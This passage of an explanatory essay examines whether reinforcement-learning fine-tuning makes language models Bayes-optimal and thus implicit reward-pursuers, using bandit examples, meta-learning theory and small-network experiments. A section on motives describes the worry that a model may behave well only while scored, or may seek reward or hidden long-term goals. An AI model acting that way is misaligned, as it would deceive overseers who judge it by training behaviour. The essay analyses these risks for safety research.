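# Bayes-optimal adaptation and the convergence assumption in RL-fine-tuned language models

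## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An agent adapts Bayes-optimally when, without knowing which version of a task it faces, it acts to earn the most reward on average, given how likely each version is and what it has observed so far. Mathematical theory and experiments with small neural networks indicate that training one network on many related tasks pushes it towards this behaviour. Some writers on AI safety extend this result to large language models, which developers now train by reinforcement learning (RL) on thousands of environments. They conclude that such a model implicitly pursues the reward used in its training. Some steps in this inference have much better support than others.

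### From pretraining to RL fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the network predicts a very large body of text well. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including text in which people solve problems or learn from their mistakes. Developers usually then train it on examples of instructions and good responses. The result is the reference model, the starting point for RL fine-tuning.

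RL fine-tuning trains a model on its own outputs. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe it as a loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an update to the weights makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. For a mathematics problem, the reward may be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. A language model's actions are tokens, so its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the next token after any stretch of text, and changing the weights changes the policy.

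The training objective commonly also includes a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model. Clay and colleagues point out that, unlike most earlier RL, this training does not have to discover good behaviour from scratch, because the model starts with strong prior knowledge and the penalty keeps it near that starting point.

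### A game with two pulls

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with a small example. A player has two levers, or "arms", and two pulls. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.55 every time. The unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability *p*, which the player doesn't know, and 0 otherwise. Before each game, the organiser draws *p* uniformly from 0 to 1, so every value is equally likely.

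Each value of *p*, which is hidden from the player, makes a different task. The task distribution is the probability of drawing each task, which here is uniform. The history is everything the player has observed, done and earned so far in the current game. The posterior is the probability of each possible task given the history. To calculate it with Bayes' rule, the player multiplies the starting probability of each value of *p* by the chance that an arm with that value would have produced the observed results, then rescales so that the total is 1.

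A player with only one pull should take the safe arm, because the unknown arm pays 0.5 on average. With two pulls, taking the safe arm twice earns 1.10. Suppose the player tries the unknown arm first instead. The first pull earns 0.5 on average, and its result shifts the posterior. A success is more likely to come from an arm with a high *p*, so after a success the expected payout of the unknown arm rises to 2/3. After a failure it drops to 1/3. The player should therefore keep the unknown arm after a success, since 2/3 is more than 0.55, and move to the safe arm after a failure. Success and failure each have probability one half before the first pull, so the plan as a whole earns

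0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

No other plan does better. Pulling the safe arm first and the unknown arm second earns 1.05, and pulling the unknown arm twice regardless of the first result earns 1.00. Pulling the unknown arm first gives up 0.05 in expected payout, but the information it provides raises the expected payout of the second pull by about 0.058. When only one pull remains, information can't improve a later choice, so a player who still has no evidence should pull the safe arm. The case for exploring is much stronger with three pulls, where the best plan that begins with the unknown arm earns 1.725 and three safe pulls earn 1.65.

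The Bayes-optimal policy for this game is to pull the unknown arm first, then pull it again only if it succeeded. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy as Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value when the tasks come from the given task distribution. This value is the policy's expected total reward on each task, multiplied by the probability of that task and summed over all tasks. "Bayes-optimal" therefore always means optimal for a particular distribution. If the organiser drew mostly bad unknown arms, with an average payout of 1/3, the best policy would be to pull the safe arm both times.

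The example also shows the difference between regret and the Bayes gap, which are easy to confuse. Regret is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action for the true task. A player who knew *p* would pick the better arm from the start and earn about 1.30 on average. The Bayes-optimal player earns about 0.19 less, and no player who doesn't know *p* can have a lower average regret. The Bayes gap is how much less a player earns on average than the Bayes-optimal player on the same task distribution. A player who always takes the safe arm never explores or adapts, yet has a Bayes gap of only 0.008, less than one per cent of the Bayes-optimal score.

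Using history helps far more in larger problems. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent with four candidate answers, all equally likely to be right. An agent whose choices cannot depend on feedback settles on one candidate and gets an average reward of 1/4. An agent that remembers which candidates have failed can eliminate them until it reaches the right one, for a reward of 1 if extra attempts carry no penalty. The paper uses this example to explain why backtracking and second attempts can be useful in a language model. If the task were already known with certainty, a detour through a wrong answer would only waste tokens.

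### Learning to adapt

A network can learn to play the two-pull game well without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. The trainer gives it some form of memory, lets it play many games with a fresh *p* each time, and reinforces the choices that led to high totals. This is called meta-training, which means training one network with memory on many tasks so that it learns to adapt within a task. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides the process into an outer loop, which changes the weights across tasks, and an inner loop, in which the network responds to what has happened so far within a single task.

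In this kind of meta-training, the weights stay fixed during the inner loop. A trained network moves to the safe arm after a failure because its memory now includes that failure. A language model's memory is its context, the text it is processing. In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour caused by the context while the weights stay fixed. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this kind of adaptation. The model makes up to three attempts at a task such as Minesweeper. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the reflection and the record of the attempt go into the context for the next one. Rewards from later attempts also count towards the actions of earlier ones, so an early move that mainly yields information can still earn credit.

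### The argument in five premises

Spelled out in full, the argument from these ideas to a claim about language models runs as follows.

1. The optimum of meta-training is Bayes-optimal for the task distribution.
2. Trained networks come close to that optimum.
3. RL on many environments is meta-training of a language model.
4. This RL runs far enough for premise 2 to apply, even though the model starts out pretrained.
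5. An agent that is Bayes-optimal for a reward has that reward as its objective.

Therefore, the model implicitly pursues the training reward.

The first premise is a mathematical result that holds under stated conditions. The second is an empirical claim, drawn mainly from *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* by Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020). They trained small networks on fourteen simple prediction and two-armed gambling tasks whose optimal behaviour they could calculate, and found that the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. They note that this result holds when the optimum is realisable, meaning that the network can represent the optimal policy, and when training converges to it. They caution that one or both conditions may not hold in more complex cases.

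People use "converges" in two senses. It can mean that the policy has reached a global optimum, so no policy scores higher, or only that the reward curve has reached a plateau, where it stops rising. The theorem concerns the global optimum, but a developer watching a training run sees at most a plateau.

The clearest defence of premise 3 is *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture. The post lists four ingredients for meta-training: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, persistent memory, and a distribution of tasks. Conjecture argues that ordinary RL has all four by default. Even "solve this maze" is a distribution of tasks if the starting position varies. The post then uses the theorem behind premise 1 to suggest that larger agents will probably learn to plan, because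 the Bayesian objective rewards weighing each action against several possible states of the world. The post describes the evidence for this as weak. Recent practice makes the comparison with meta-training more natural than it was in 2023. For instance, the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on a language model across more than 10,000 environments in over 20 domains.

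There are still reasons for doubt. Jiang and colleagues contrast meta-training with standard RL on language models, which treats each attempt at a task as independent of the others. They observe that standard RL often produces a fixed policy that explores poorly. In single-answer tasks, scoring happens after the response ends, so the model never sees a reward in its context. Its history contains only the prompt and its own reasoning, which is much less information than the player in the two-pull game has. Zhang and colleagues add that a policy can be optimal under conventional RL just by memorising the answers to its training problems.

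We still assume premise 3 for the sake of argument, because many current environments do involve long interactions with informative feedback, and the argument should be considered in the setting that suits it best. We then examine the other four premises in turn.

The argument depends on premise 4 more than the premise's wording suggests. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues started from random weights and were trained only on the experiment's tasks. A language model starts RL with habits and knowledge from pretraining, and the KL penalty may keep it close to them. How far RL moves the model depends partly on how much RL it gets. The AI developer Anthropic notes in its *Persona selection model* that the scale of post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RL, grew substantially during 2025, and expects the growth to continue. A conclusion about premise 4 that was right for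 the models of 2024 may therefore not apply to later ones.

The fifth premise links an agent's behaviour to its objective. An implicit objective is the goal that best predicts what a trained agent does, including in new situations, whether or not the agent represents that goal. The argument's conclusion is that the training reward is the model's implicit objective. This is weaker than saying that the model engages in reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because it expects them to score well with whatever assigns the training reward. *Physics of RL*, a post on how reward-seeking might emerge, notes that a model can learn actions that earn high reward without ever representing reward. Its limiting case is a memorised table of good actions for every training environment. The two-pull game is a smaller example. A device that follows the rule "try the unknown arm, and stay with it only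 if it pays" is Bayes-optimal for the game, though it contains no estimate of *p* and no notion of payout beyond the test for staying.

### What depends on the conclusion

Developers mostly judge a model by how it behaves in training and in tests, and some researchers worry that a model may behave well only while someone is scoring it. If it behaves well as a means to reward, it may stop wherever reward no longer depends on good behaviour, or wherever some other behaviour would score better. A model that had come to value honest work for its own sake could have the same training record. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* states that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

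Predictions about the motive vary widely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists three: after RL, powerful AI systems may pursue reward for its own sake, follow a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each prediction has defenders, who can all point out that a system with the motive they predict would do well in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, likewise holds that several quite different families of motives can produce the behaviour that RL favours most. Training scores alone therefore cannot settle which prediction is right. If the argument from Bayes-optimality worked, it would avoid this problem by deriving the model's objective from the mathematics of its training, so nobody would need to look inside the model or wait for it to misbehave.

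## Why an optimum of meta-training is Bayes-optimal, and under what conditions

The argument's first premise is that the optimum of meta-training is Bayes-optimal for the task distribution. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) sets out the mathematics behind this premise. It starts with agents that only predict, because their outputs can't affect the data that come next, and then turns to agents that act.

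### Prediction

In each round of training, the trainer draws a hidden task, θ, with probability P(θ). The task generates a sequence of observations, τ, and the network predicts each observation from the ones before it. The trainer adjusts the network to minimize a loss. For prediction, this is usually the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to what happened. If the network assigned probability 0.9 to an event that then occurs, the loss is 0.11, and if it assigned 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

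If Q(τ) is the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence, its expected loss over all tasks is

− Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) log Q(τ).

The network never sees θ, so the term log Q(τ) depends only on the sequence. The task appears only in the weights, and one can add those up first. The expected loss then becomes

− Σ_τ P(τ) log Q(τ), where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ).

P(τ) is the mixture over tasks, which is the probability of the sequence when the task is unknown. The new expression equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the mixture and the network's distribution. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the loss has a single minimum, where the network's distribution equals the mixture.

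A mixture sounds like a fixed average of what the different tasks would predict, but it adapts. Dividing the mixture's probability for a sequence by its probability for the same sequence without the last observation gives the prediction for that observation:

P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past).

The first factor on the right is the posterior over tasks. The best predictor therefore averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability given the observations so far. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive distribution.

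Among all the training sequences that start with the same observations, the tasks that produced them occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities. A network that learns how often each observation comes next after that start has therefore learned the posterior average of the tasks' predictions, even though no step of the training calculates a posterior.

Ortega and colleagues also bound how much worse a predictor does when it doesn't know the task. The mixture includes the true task with weight P(θ), so it assigns any sequence at least P(θ) times the probability that the true task assigns it. Its total extra log-loss, compared with a predictor that knows the task, is therefore at most log(1/P(θ)) for a sequence of any length. With 1,000 equally likely tasks, this bound is 6.9 nats in total, and the average per observation shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

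A coin with an unknown bias shows the whole calculation. The trainer draws the probability of heads, *p*, uniformly from 0 to 1 and tosses the coin *n* times, getting *h* heads. The posterior density of *p* is proportional to p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), and the average of *p* under that density is

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

The best predictor therefore gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first toss, 2/3 after one head and 11/12 after ten heads in a row. The unknown arm in the two-pull game is the same kind of coin, so its expected payout is 1/2 before a pull and 2/3 after a success.

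The formula depends only on the number of heads and the number of tosses, so heads followed by tails leads to the same prediction as tails followed by heads. These two counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to predicting future tosses. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences, but a predictor only has to distinguish eleven cases, one for each possible number of heads.

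Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states, they saw a lattice much like the one the theory predicts for the two counts. They caution that the loss doesn't force a network to learn the most compact summary, and that runs with different random starting weights can end with different internal arrangements. On sequences longer than those in training, accuracy depends on how well the network generalises. The theorem therefore determines what an optimal network predicts for sequences of the kind it trained on, but not how it computes those predictions.

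### Adding actions

When the agent acts, its history contains its own actions as well as observations and rewards, but only the observations and rewards change the posterior over tasks. The agent chose its actions without knowing the task, so the choices themselves are not evidence about which task it faces.

Meta-training now maximises the total reward averaged over tasks:

Σ_θ P(θ) × (expected total reward of the policy on task θ).

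A Bayes-optimal policy is defined as one that maximises this same quantity, so the first premise is close to a tautology. The mathematics adds a description of how such a policy behaves.

Let V(h) be the highest expected reward that an agent can still earn after history *h*. It is zero once the task has ended. At any earlier point,

V(h) = max_a Σ_o P(o | h, a) [ r + V(h, a, o) ].

Here *a* is an action, *o* is what the agent observes next, including the reward *r*, and V(h, a, o) is the value of the history *h* extended by *a* and *o*. The probability of each observation is again a posterior average, Σ_θ P(θ | h) P(o | θ, h, a). This recursion is a Bellman equation, meaning that it expresses the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that can follow it. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar,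 Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) gives the corresponding equation for any given policy, with costs in place of rewards.

We solve the recursion backwards from the end. In the two-pull game, this means finding the best second pull after each possible result of the first, then comparing the two options for the first pull. Exploration adds value in this equation only through the better choices it allows later.

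The same equation governs an ordinary Markov decision process, a model of decision-making in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. In an unknown task, these probabilities also depend on the hidden θ, so the visible state isn't enough. Adding the agent's information about θ to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary but much larger Markov decision process, usually called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, calls the enlarged states "hyperstates" and notes that their number grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

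This growth makes exact solutions rare. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto describe the general problem as intractable, but they note that bandit problems, including games with several independent arms, have optimal strategies that can be computed fairly efficiently. Meta-training uses a great deal of computation in advance, without solving the recursion explicitly, to produce a network that responds quickly to each history. These responses may still be only approximations.

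### Learning from experts instead of rewards

Correct Bayesian updating is not enough to make an agent Bayes-optimal. Ortega and colleagues show this with a second way of training a network on the same tasks. Each training task has an expert who knows θ and always takes the best action for it. The network acts by its own policy, and at each step the loss measures how much probability the network gave to the action the expert would have taken.

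By the same argument as for prediction, the loss is lowest when the agent takes each action with the posterior probability that the expert would choose it. This is Thompson sampling, which amounts to drawing a task from the posterior and acting as if it were the true one.

In the two-pull game, an expert pulls the unknown arm whenever *p* is above 0.55. A Thompson sampler therefore starts with the unknown arm 45% of the time. If it does, it pulls that arm again with probability 0.70 after a success and 0.20 after a failure. Its expected total is about 1.074, which is less than both the Bayes-optimal 1.108 and the 1.10 from always taking the safe arm. The sampler's posterior is exactly right at every step, but its choices don't depend on how useful the result of a pull would be for the next one.

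*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking example, in which a robot has to deliver a package in an unfamiliar building. A Thompson sampler tries one plausible office after another, each time acting as if it knew that office was the right one. It never reads the building's directory, which would show the right office, because a robot that already knew the office would have no reason to read it. A Bayes-optimal robot would read the directory whenever it expected the detour to take less time than searching.

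The training signal therefore matters as much as the choice of tasks. A network that learned by imitating experts who already knew the answer may adapt perfectly to new evidence and still fail to maximise reward. Ortega and colleagues add that a Bayes-optimal policy is far harder to learn than Thompson sampling, because no expert can supply the right actions and the network has to discover them.

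### The conditions

The derivation assumes that the network can represent the optimum. If it can't, training can do no better than the best policy the network can represent. For prediction with log-loss, this is the representable distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the mixture, so it approximates Bayesian prediction as well as the network allows. But when training maximises reward, the best representable policy may not adapt at all. For example, a player who cannot make the second pull depend on the first does best by always taking the safe arm.

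For large problems, probably no practical network can represent the exact optimum. If computing a Bayes-optimal action is intractable in general, we shouldn't expect a network that does a fixed amount of computation per step to manage it for every task distribution. A language model that reasons at length before acting can do more computation, which relaxes this limit but doesn't remove it.

Realisability also requires the network's memory to be able to hold a sufficient statistic of the history. A coin predictor that can store only the latest toss gives heads a probability of 2/3 after ten heads in a row, instead of the correct 11/12. The counts of heads and tails would be enough and are easy to store, but many tasks have no such compact summary. Ortega and colleagues note that if no two histories are equivalent, the number of cases the network has to distinguish grows exponentially with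 the length of the task.

Memory must also start from the same state in every task, so that the network always begins with the prior P(θ). If memory carried over between rounds of the two-pull game, a failure of the last unknown arm could lower the network's estimate for the new one, even though the organiser draws a fresh *p*. A language model normally starts fresh in each context, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks does not. Ortega and colleagues argue that a form of meta-learning can arise even without deliberate resets, when an agent with limited memory keeps returning to the same memory state. The trainer then has little control over what the agent learns.

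The theorem also assumes a fixed task distribution. If the developer keeps changing the mix of tasks, the optimum changes too, and the network may never settle at the optimum for any one mix. Even if training on a fixed distribution succeeds, the policy is optimal only for tasks drawn from that distribution.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) bounds how far the posterior of an exactly Bayes-optimal predictor remains from the true task after T observations. The leading term of the bound is proportional to log(1/π)/T, where π is the density that the training distribution gives to the true task, so rarer tasks take longer to identify. If the training distribution gives the true task no density, the error need not vanish, however many observations the predictor receives.

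Unlike a predictor, an acting agent influences which data it gets, so during training it sees only the histories that its own actions lead to. An agent that gives up on the unknown arm early never learns what to do after that arm succeeds. The procedure of Ortega and colleagues therefore starts with nearly random actions and makes the policy gradually more decisive, so that the network can estimate the value of each action before it commits to some of them. The right speed is found by trial and error. Expected reward also depends only on the histories that a policy reaches, so two optimal policies can behave differently after histories that neither reaches.

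A related condition is that policy improvement has finished. The value of an action depends on what the agent will do next, which keeps changing during training. If a player of the two-pull game always takes the safe arm second, starting with the unknown arm earns 1.05 and starting with the safe arm earns 1.10. Exploring raises the score only if the player has also learned to stay with the unknown arm after a success. A player who always takes the safe arm would therefore have to make both changes together to improve, and training could plateau there without reaching the global optimum.

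Training must also reach the global optimum. Ortega and colleagues assume this throughout and call it "a very strong assumption". They write that whether it holds depends on the design of the network, the shape of the loss, the optimisation method, the memory capacity and the difficulty of the tasks. They don't say how to tell from a training run whether the optimum is near.

The result also assumes that the objective is expected reward alone, so adding a KL penalty changes the optimum. Expected reward does not account for risk, so the optimal policy would take a large gamble for a tiny improvement in average reward.

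Developers can control some of these conditions. Resetting the memory is easy, and keeping the task distribution fixed is at least possible. It is much harder to establish that a large network can represent the optimum or has reached it, and the argument about language models depends on both.

### Measuring the distance from the optimum

Since no real network meets all the conditions exactly, the practical question is how far it falls short. The Bayes gap measures this, and Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, show how it fits into a model's total error. They study models that see a few examples of an unknown function in their context and then predict its value at a new point. For squared error they prove that

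in-context risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The in-context risk is the model's average squared error. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the posterior mean, which is the best possible prediction. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even after perfect use of the context. The proof splits the model's error into two parts, the difference between the prediction and the posterior mean and the difference between the posterior mean and the true value. The second part averages to zero under the posterior, so the cross term in the squared error also averages to zero, and the risk equals the Bayes gap plus the average posterior variance.

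More or better training can reduce only the Bayes gap. Only more context can reduce the posterior variance.

Suppose three predictors estimate the coin's *p* after ten tosses. The Bayesian one, (h + 1)/12, has an average squared error of 0.0139, all of it posterior variance. A predictor that always answers 1/2 has an error of 0.0833, and therefore a Bayes gap of 0.0694. A predictor that reports the fraction of heads so far, h/10, has an error of 0.0167 and a Bayes gap of 0.0028, even though it has no prior or posterior. A small Bayes gap is therefore evidence that a model's answers are close to the Bayesian ones, but not evidence of which rule produces them.

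Regret divides up in the same way, into the Bayes gap and the unavoidable price of not knowing the task.

Because the gap is an average over the task distribution, it can be small even when the network fails badly on rare tasks. A network that loses one point of reward on one task in a thousand, and is optimal on the rest, has a gap of only 0.001. Near-optimality on average is therefore weaker than near-optimality on every task, and the difference matters more when predicting behaviour in unusual situations.

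The theorem of Ortega and colleagues describes the optimum but not how fast training approaches it. It doesn't specify how large the Bayes gap will be after a given number of updates, or guarantee that the gap will shrink steadily. Wakayama and Suzuki prove a rate in the amount of data rather than the number of updates. For a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that gives equal attention to every example, they bound the gap by two kinds of error. One depends on how finely the network can represent the Bayesian predictor, and the other falls as the number of training prompts and the number of examples in each increase.

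They checked the trend with a small GPT-2-type network trained on a mixture of two families of regression problems. A formula combining the two quantities explained 91% of the variation in the measured Bayes gap, while formulas using only one explained 3% or less. From this and the theory, they suggest that posterior variance is in practice the only error left for large language models, given their enormous pretraining data.

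The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss on the training data, which is the assumption in question. It also covers only prediction from examples that don't depend on the model's actions, whereas an RL agent has to generate its own data.

### When there are only finitely many training tasks

So far the trainer could draw a fresh task in every round. Real training sets are finite, and a network trained repeatedly on the same *N* tasks is optimised for those *N*. Azizian and Hasan describe two possible targets. One is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the sampled tasks, which treats every new problem as one of the *N*. The other is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the distribution that the tasks came from. If the organiser of the two-pull game happened to draw only values of *p* below 0.4 for training, always taking the safe arm would be optimal for the sample but slightly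 suboptimal for the game's full distribution of *p*.

Tamar and colleagues offer the first formal analysis for RL of how many tasks it takes to close this difference. What they call regret is a Bayes gap, measuring how much worse the best policy for the sampled tasks does than the Bayes-optimal policy for the true distribution.

Their first guarantee requires a number of training tasks that grows exponentially with task length, and they prove that this is unavoidable without further assumptions. The proof uses a family of tasks that each have a binary code. As the agent moves through a task, its observations spell out the code, usually correctly. At the end it must choose an action, and knowing the right action for other codes doesn't help it find the right one for this code. With 20-digit codes there are about a million tasks. A million random draws still miss roughly 37% of them, and on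 those the agent can only guess.

This is a worst case, because nothing that the agent learns on one task helps with another. Tamar and colleagues show that better guarantees are possible in two situations, provided that the training objective includes a penalty that discourages the policy from being too decisive:

- If any outcome that can occur in one task can also occur in every other, the guarantee no longer depends on the number of possible histories. It can still worsen exponentially with task length, since small differences in probability multiply at each step.
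- If there is only a limited number of distinct tasks, the exponential dependence disappears. The guarantee then depends on the probability of the rarest task, which the sample has to contain often enough.

They also observe that the agent does better when it gets several attempts at the same task. In the example with codes, it could try an action, see the reward and choose correctly from then on, whatever the training tasks were. A general habit of trying things and learning from the results can therefore make up for a small sample of training tasks.

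*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) first estimates the task distribution from the sampled training tasks, then finds the Bayes-optimal policy for that estimate. The estimate spreads some probability around each sampled task, so that similar tasks also count as possible. If two task distributions are close, any policy earns nearly the same under both, so a policy that is optimal for one is nearly optimal for the other. The Bayes gap is at most proportional to the task length times the error in the estimated distribution.

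This replaces exponential growth in the length of the task with exponential growth in the number of dimensions along which tasks vary. The guarantee also requires a bounded range of tasks and a smooth task distribution, without spikes or sudden jumps. In the most favourable case that Rimon and colleagues allow, the bound shrinks roughly as (log N / N)^(1/(2 + d)), where *d* is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes about eight times as many tasks if they vary along one dimension, and about 4,000 times as many if they vary along ten. When tasks vary mostly along a few directions, the exponent depends on the number of those directions instead, but finding them adds its own error.

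Their experiment used a one-dimensional task in which an agent has to find a goal hidden on a half-circle. The Bayes-optimal strategy is to search along the arc and, once the goal's location is known, go straight there. They trained an existing meta-RL method on 10, 20, 30 or 40 goal positions and tested it on 50 new ones. With 40 training tasks it performed almost optimally, and with 10 it failed to generalise. Adding artificial tasks drawn from the estimated distribution gave a modest improvement with 20 or 30 training tasks, but made no difference with 10 or 40.

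Azizian and Hasan reach a compatible conclusion for prediction. Their bound requires many more training tasks than observations within each task. They cite earlier experiments on linear regression, in which networks needed thousands of tasks to use contexts of 16 or 64 examples optimally, and note that such figures vary widely between settings. They also find that including more extreme tasks in the training distribution prepares a model better for unusual ones, but the model then needs more training tasks to generalise reliably.

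It's unclear what this theory guarantees for a language model trained on some 10,000 environments, as in the LongCat report. If each environment were one task, the shrinking factor in the bound of Rimon and colleagues would be about 0.10 for tasks that vary in one dimension and 0.87 for tasks that vary in fifty, where the theory would guarantee almost nothing. But one environment can generate many tasks, and nobody knows in how many dimensions coding, mathematics and web-browsing tasks vary. A model could also perform well despite a weak guarantee, because the bounds ignore most of what real tasks have in common and everything the model learned in pretraining.

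All the RL bounds above also apply to policies that are exactly optimal for the training sample or for the estimated distribution. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that computing such policies is intractable even for medium-sized problems. They add that stopping short of the optimum may not hurt, because in supervised learning the imperfect solutions found by standard training methods often generalise better. If this is true in RL too, a network could do well on new tasks partly because it had not converged to the optimum for its training tasks.

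## What small networks learn with full and with partial meta-training

The second premise is that trained networks come close to the Bayes-optimal policy. Testing it requires tasks simple enough that researchers can calculate the optimum and compare the network with it. Mikulik and colleagues chose fourteen such tasks in 2020, and researchers have since studied networks that fall short of the optimum.

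### Networks that reach the optimum

In ten of the fourteen tasks, the network only makes predictions. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws a hidden parameter, such as the bias of a coin, and the network predicts 20 observations one at a time. Three tasks use a coin, three use a three-sided die, two use a bell curve with an unknown mean, and two use an exponential distribution, which often describes waiting times. Tasks of the same type differ in how the trainer draws the parameter. In one coin task, all biases are equally likely; in another, extreme biases are more common; and in the third, most coins rarely land heads.

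The other four tasks are bandits with two unknown arms and 20 pulls. In two of them the reward is either 1 or 0, and in the other two it follows a bell curve. Later rewards count for less, with the last pull weighted about 38% as much as the first. The benchmark agent gives each arm a score called a Gittins index, which depends only on that arm's own results and includes the value of learning more about it. The agent then pulls the arm with the higher score. This rule is optimal only for games with no fixed end, so the benchmark for 20 pulls may fall slightly short of the optimum.

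The networks have a layer of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which update a set of stored numbers after each observation. Prediction networks have 32 units per layer and store 64 numbers, while bandit networks have 256 units per layer and store 512. Mikulik and colleagues trained the prediction networks for 10 million steps and the bandit networks for 100 million, and repeated the training ten times for each task with different random starting weights.

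To compare predictions, the researchers gave the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor the same observations, summed the KL divergence between their predictions over the 20 steps, and averaged the total over 500 episodes. Two optimal bandit policies can choose different arms when both arms are equally good, so for bandits the researchers compared average rewards to estimate the Bayes gap. By these measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents. The networks also kept adapting well in 30-step episodes, although training episodes had only 20 steps.

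The ten runs for each task differed early in training and then converged on much the same behaviour. Performance improved at different points in training for different parts of an episode. A network from the middle of training can therefore be nearly optimal at some steps and clearly worse at others, and its average score would not show the difference.

Two side experiments help to separate the theorem's conditions. A prediction network with only three units per layer has enough memory for these tasks in principle, but the smallest networks needed more training and converged less smoothly. A network that can represent the optimum may therefore still have trouble reaching it.

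The second experiment replaced the LSTM with a network that sees only the last few steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. A window as long as the episode restored performance almost completely on the die tasks and one of the bell-curve tasks, but on other tasks performance levelled off. A network that sees the whole episode has all the information it needs, so the remaining shortfall presumably comes from its architecture or training.

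### Inside the trained networks

Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks arrive at their answers in the same way as a Bayesian agent, using the idea of simulation from computer science. Agent A simulates agent B if every memory state of B can be translated into a state of A so that both agents give the same outputs and their states still correspond after each new observation.

A small additional network learned to translate one agent's memory into the other's, and two errors measure the quality of the translation. The state error is the difference between the translated memory and the other agent's memory after the same history. The output error is the difference in behaviour when an agent continues from a translated memory.

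Translating the trained network's memory into the Bayesian agent's memory left both errors almost negligible, which means the Bayes-optimal agent can simulate the network. The reverse translation was less successful. On some tasks, a network that continued from a translated Bayesian memory gave noticeably different outputs.

Coin tosses show why this can happen. Heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads contain the same number of heads, so they lead to the same Bayesian state. The network may store them as two different states, even if it makes the same prediction from both. A translator can map both network states to the one Bayesian state, but it can't recover which network state it came from, because the Bayesian state doesn't record the order of the tosses. Training doesn't reward the network for discarding irrelevant details, so this asymmetry is compatible with optimal behaviour.

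More surprisingly, the state error of untrained networks was often no higher than that of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to move through a different series of memory states for every history. These states therefore store the history, and a translator can recover the Bayesian quantities from them even though the network has never learned to use those quantities.

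Their compression step supports the same conclusion. Before translating, they reduced the network's memory to the two to four dimensions the Bayesian agent needs. These dimensions captured 93–98% of the variation in the memory before training and 88–97% after it. Compact memory states from which one can read off a posterior are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned Bayesian inference, unless its outputs also match the Bayesian agent's.

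Mikulik and colleagues suggest that meta-training could approximate Bayes-optimal agents for problems that nobody can solve exactly. Cognitive scientists could then use a converged network as the ideal learner against which they compare people's choices. But without a known optimum, they couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from the person's errors or the network's. The fourteen tasks avoid this difficulty because their optima are known. Mikulik and colleagues leave open what kind of suboptimal policy results when the network cannot represent the optimum or training does not reach it.

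### When training repeats a limited set of tasks

Later experiments with transformers give part of the answer. Most of them study prediction on a fixed set of training tasks.

Suppose a trainer uses only two kinds of coin, equally often, one landing heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. After 51 heads and 49 tails, the second kind is 16 times as likely as the first, so the Bayes-optimal predictor for these coins gives heads a probability of 0.76 on the next toss. A Bayesian predictor that starts by treating all biases as equally likely gives 0.51, which is much more accurate if the coin is a new, fair one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the first predictor memorising and the second generalising. Both are Bayesian, but the memorising predictor's prior contains only the training tasks. It has the lowest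 possible training loss, so it is the optimum that the theorem describes.

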